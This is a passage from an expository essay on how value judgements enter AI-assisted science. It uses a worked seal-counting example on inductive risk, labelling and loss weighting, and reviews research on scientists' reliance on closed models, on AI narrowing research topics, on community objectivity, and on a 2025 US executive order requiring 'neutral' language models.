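Specialists can also object to a prior that is written down. For instance, lenders' losses when borrowers default tend to form two clusters, which a general-purpose generator may not reproduce. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that such a mismatch can make a model's predictions less accurate and its probabilities less reliable. A bank can test for this before using the model.

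### When is a probability a finding?

Even people who agree on a prior may disagree about what to report. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 under the name inductive risk.

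Suppose a fishing fleet must stay away from any patch of ice where the seal counter reports a seal. A false alarm reduces the fleet's catch, which we can count as 1 unit of harm. A miss lets boats disturb the seals, which a conservation agency considers nine times as bad. If a smudge has a probability *p* of being a seal, the expected harm is 1 − *p* if it is reported and 9*p* if it is left out. By the agency's weighting, reporting does less harm when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 0.1. The fleet's owner considers the two mistakes equally bad, and so would report a seal only when *p* is above 0.5.

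The agency would therefore report a smudge with a 0.3 probability of being a seal, and the owner would not. The agency's expected loss is 2.7 if it leaves the smudge out and 0.7 if it reports it. The owner's is 0.3 if it is left out and 0.7 if it is reported. If an area contained 1,000 such smudges, the agency's map would show 1,000 seals and the owner's would show none, although both would expect about 300.

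Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let other people act on it, rather than accept or reject it themselves. He argued that one hypothesis may have many uses, and no single threshold could suit them all. This is good advice for the seal counter, because if it reports its 1,000 probabilities, anyone can add them up and get 300, a total that neither map shows.

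Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and so has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. Douglas added that scientists make similar decisions long before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the poison dioxin and disagreed about how many tumours they showed. Someone who classifies a borderline slide has to choose a classification even though the evidence is unclear.

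The same thing happens when people label data for a learning system. Suppose that among 100 similarly shaped smudges, the analysts are sure that 20 are seals and 60 are not, and can't tell about the other 20. If they want to avoid missing seals, they may label all the doubtful ones as seals, and the program will learn to give such smudges a probability of 0.4. If they want to avoid false alarms, they may label the doubtful ones as not seals, and it will learn 0.2. Jeffrey's scientist could report either number without knowing that it depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse.

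Training can have a similar effect. Engineers often increase the penalty for missing rare cases. If a common training penalty counts a missed seal nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the network's best output for a smudge with a true probability *p* is no longer *p*. It is

9*p* / (9*p* + 1 − *p*),

which is about 0.79 when *p* is 0.3. Users can reverse this calculation if the engineers tell them about the penalty. To reverse the labelling, they would have to go back to the images.

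Scientists could make Jeffrey's advice safer by reporting a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4. That would be enough for the agency and the owner, because the whole range is above 0.1 and below 0.5. It would not help someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, because their threshold of one third falls within the range. So reporting probabilities reduces the value judgements scientists make but does not eliminate them.

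### Who makes the choices now

A few companies make many of these choices for a large number of scientists. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model, which outsiders can query but not download, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of the papers that used a closed model, 95% used one from OpenAI. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, and a third of the papers relied on at least one model that its company had since shut down. Readers who suspect that the output of a discontinued model reflected its built-in assumptions can no longer repeat the experiment through any official service.

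Language processing is an extreme case, since language models are often what its researchers study. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers from many sciences, reports that image models are the most used and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, dominate. Open-weight models were also common in the papers Dong and colleagues studied, but about two thirds of the papers that used one relied on a model from Meta. Scientists can keep and test a model they download, but they usually can't trace how it came by its expectations, because developers usually keep the training data private.

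AI may also influence which questions scientists ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together, then compared how widely batches of papers spread out. Batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range. These papers were concentrated on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

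AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so this is evidence that they cluster, but not yet that science as a whole has narrowed. But what the archive contains would matter more as AI use grows. If satellites photograph one species of seal every week and another hardly ever, researchers who use AI to count seals will naturally study the first.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in applications to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated from the wording how much of each summary a language model had written or revised, then compared applications and awards from the same scientist. Heavier use was associated with projects more similar to those the agency had recently funded. Awards with heavy use ranked lower in distinctiveness than those with light use, by about 5 percentile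 points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. At the NIH, heavier use was also associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher.

These are correlations, and scientists may turn to a language model when they already have a conventional idea. But style alone does not seem to explain them. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries from 2021, the summaries' distinctiveness scores barely changed.

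Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, report that among more than a million publications, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. Part of the advantage may come from the citations, since AI papers attract more of them. The result seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two are compatible, because a hundred papers could each combine two ideas for the first time and still all study the same subject, one with plenty of data.

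### Who should choose?

One proposal is to let the same people keep choosing the assumptions but require them to publish their choices. Experts who disagree could then rerun the analysis with each other's priors and stop arguing if the answer hardly changes. If one prior is better supported, publication lets others show it, as Bouadi and colleagues did by changing only the generator.

Most learning systems have no prior that anyone could publish in this way. Readers could not learn a language model's assumptions about seals from its parameters. Dong and colleagues ask only for a checklist that gives the exact version of each model, how the researchers got access to it, whether it is still available, how others could repeat the work once it is gone, and what it cost. The checklist would not reveal a model's assumptions, but other scientists would at least know which model to test. Research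 teams could also publish their labelling rules, error penalties and instructions, which are short enough to read.

Another proposal is to give the same data to several independent teams with different priors, as the Event Horizon Telescope did to make its pictures of a black hole. Scientists then have to decide what to do with several answers, and weighting them equally can be a mistake. For example, after 7 of 10 checked smudges turned out to be seals, the ecologist who began with no idea what share of the smudges were seals estimated 0.67, and the one who expected mostly shadows estimated 0.40. The simple average is 0.53.

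The checks also test the priors. The first ecologist's prior gave a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091, to finding exactly 7 seals, and the second's gave about 0.0018. If both priors start with equal weight, Bayes' rule now favours the first by about 51 to 1. Averaging the two estimates with those odds as weights gives 0.66, so the second prior has little effect. This works only if the data are more probable under one prior than the other. When they aren't, as with the counts that lumped seals and shadows together, an honest report has to include both answers. The teams also need to be independent, which they are not if they all rely on the same company's model.

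The philosopher Helen Longino would want the critics to vary as well as the priors. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that objectivity belongs to a community more than to any one scientist, because people rarely notice their own assumptions and others can point them out. She thought a community needs recognised places for criticism, members who change their views in response to it, shared standards, and an equal hearing for qualified critics.

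Sandra Harding went further, with an ideal she called strong objectivity. She wanted scientists to examine their own social position as critically as their evidence, and to begin research from the lives of people at the margins of society, who may notice assumptions that suit everyone else. Sublime's example of software meant to detect criminality from faces fits her argument. The people it would flag have much more reason than its designers to ask whether a face can reveal a crime.

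Critics worry that this approach makes disputes endless, or gives weak ideas as much attention as strong ones. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Longino's shared standards are a partial defence, because people who keep ignoring good answers to their objections are no longer taking part on equal terms. When the evidence doesn't settle a disagreement between experts, her approach keeps it visible, and an outsider may notice an assumption that both sides share.

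Criticism from different standpoints is especially useful for deciding how bad each kind of error is. Ecologists can estimate how often the seal counter will miss a seal, but no experiment can show that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever is publicly accountable for the fishery should decide that after hearing from the fleet and the conservationists, and before the analysts start labelling.

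Governments can also demand neutrality. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US agencies to buy only language models that met two principles. The first, truth-seeking, was that models should give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", was that developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order did not cover how scientists do research.

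The principle of truth-seeking handles both hard cases sensibly, since it calls for admitting uncertainty when experts disagree and for accuracy when one view is better supported. The principle of neutrality is harder to apply. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, so it took a side in one of the disputes it was meant to keep out of the models. It could also pressure developers to present a well-supported finding as one opinion among several because a political party rejects it. Andrews repeats a warning from Douglas, Longino and others that denying the influence of values on science only protects those values from criticism, and a company that has to call its model neutral has a reason to deny that influence. A better idea in the order was to let companies comply by disclosing information such as a model's instructions and test results.

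Studies of how immigration affects support for welfare can measure either the stock or the flow of immigrants, and an official could call either measure biased. Requiring an AI agent to be "neutral" therefore does little to settle which one it should use. An agency could instead require the agent to run the analysis both ways and report both results, and could check whether the agent had done so.
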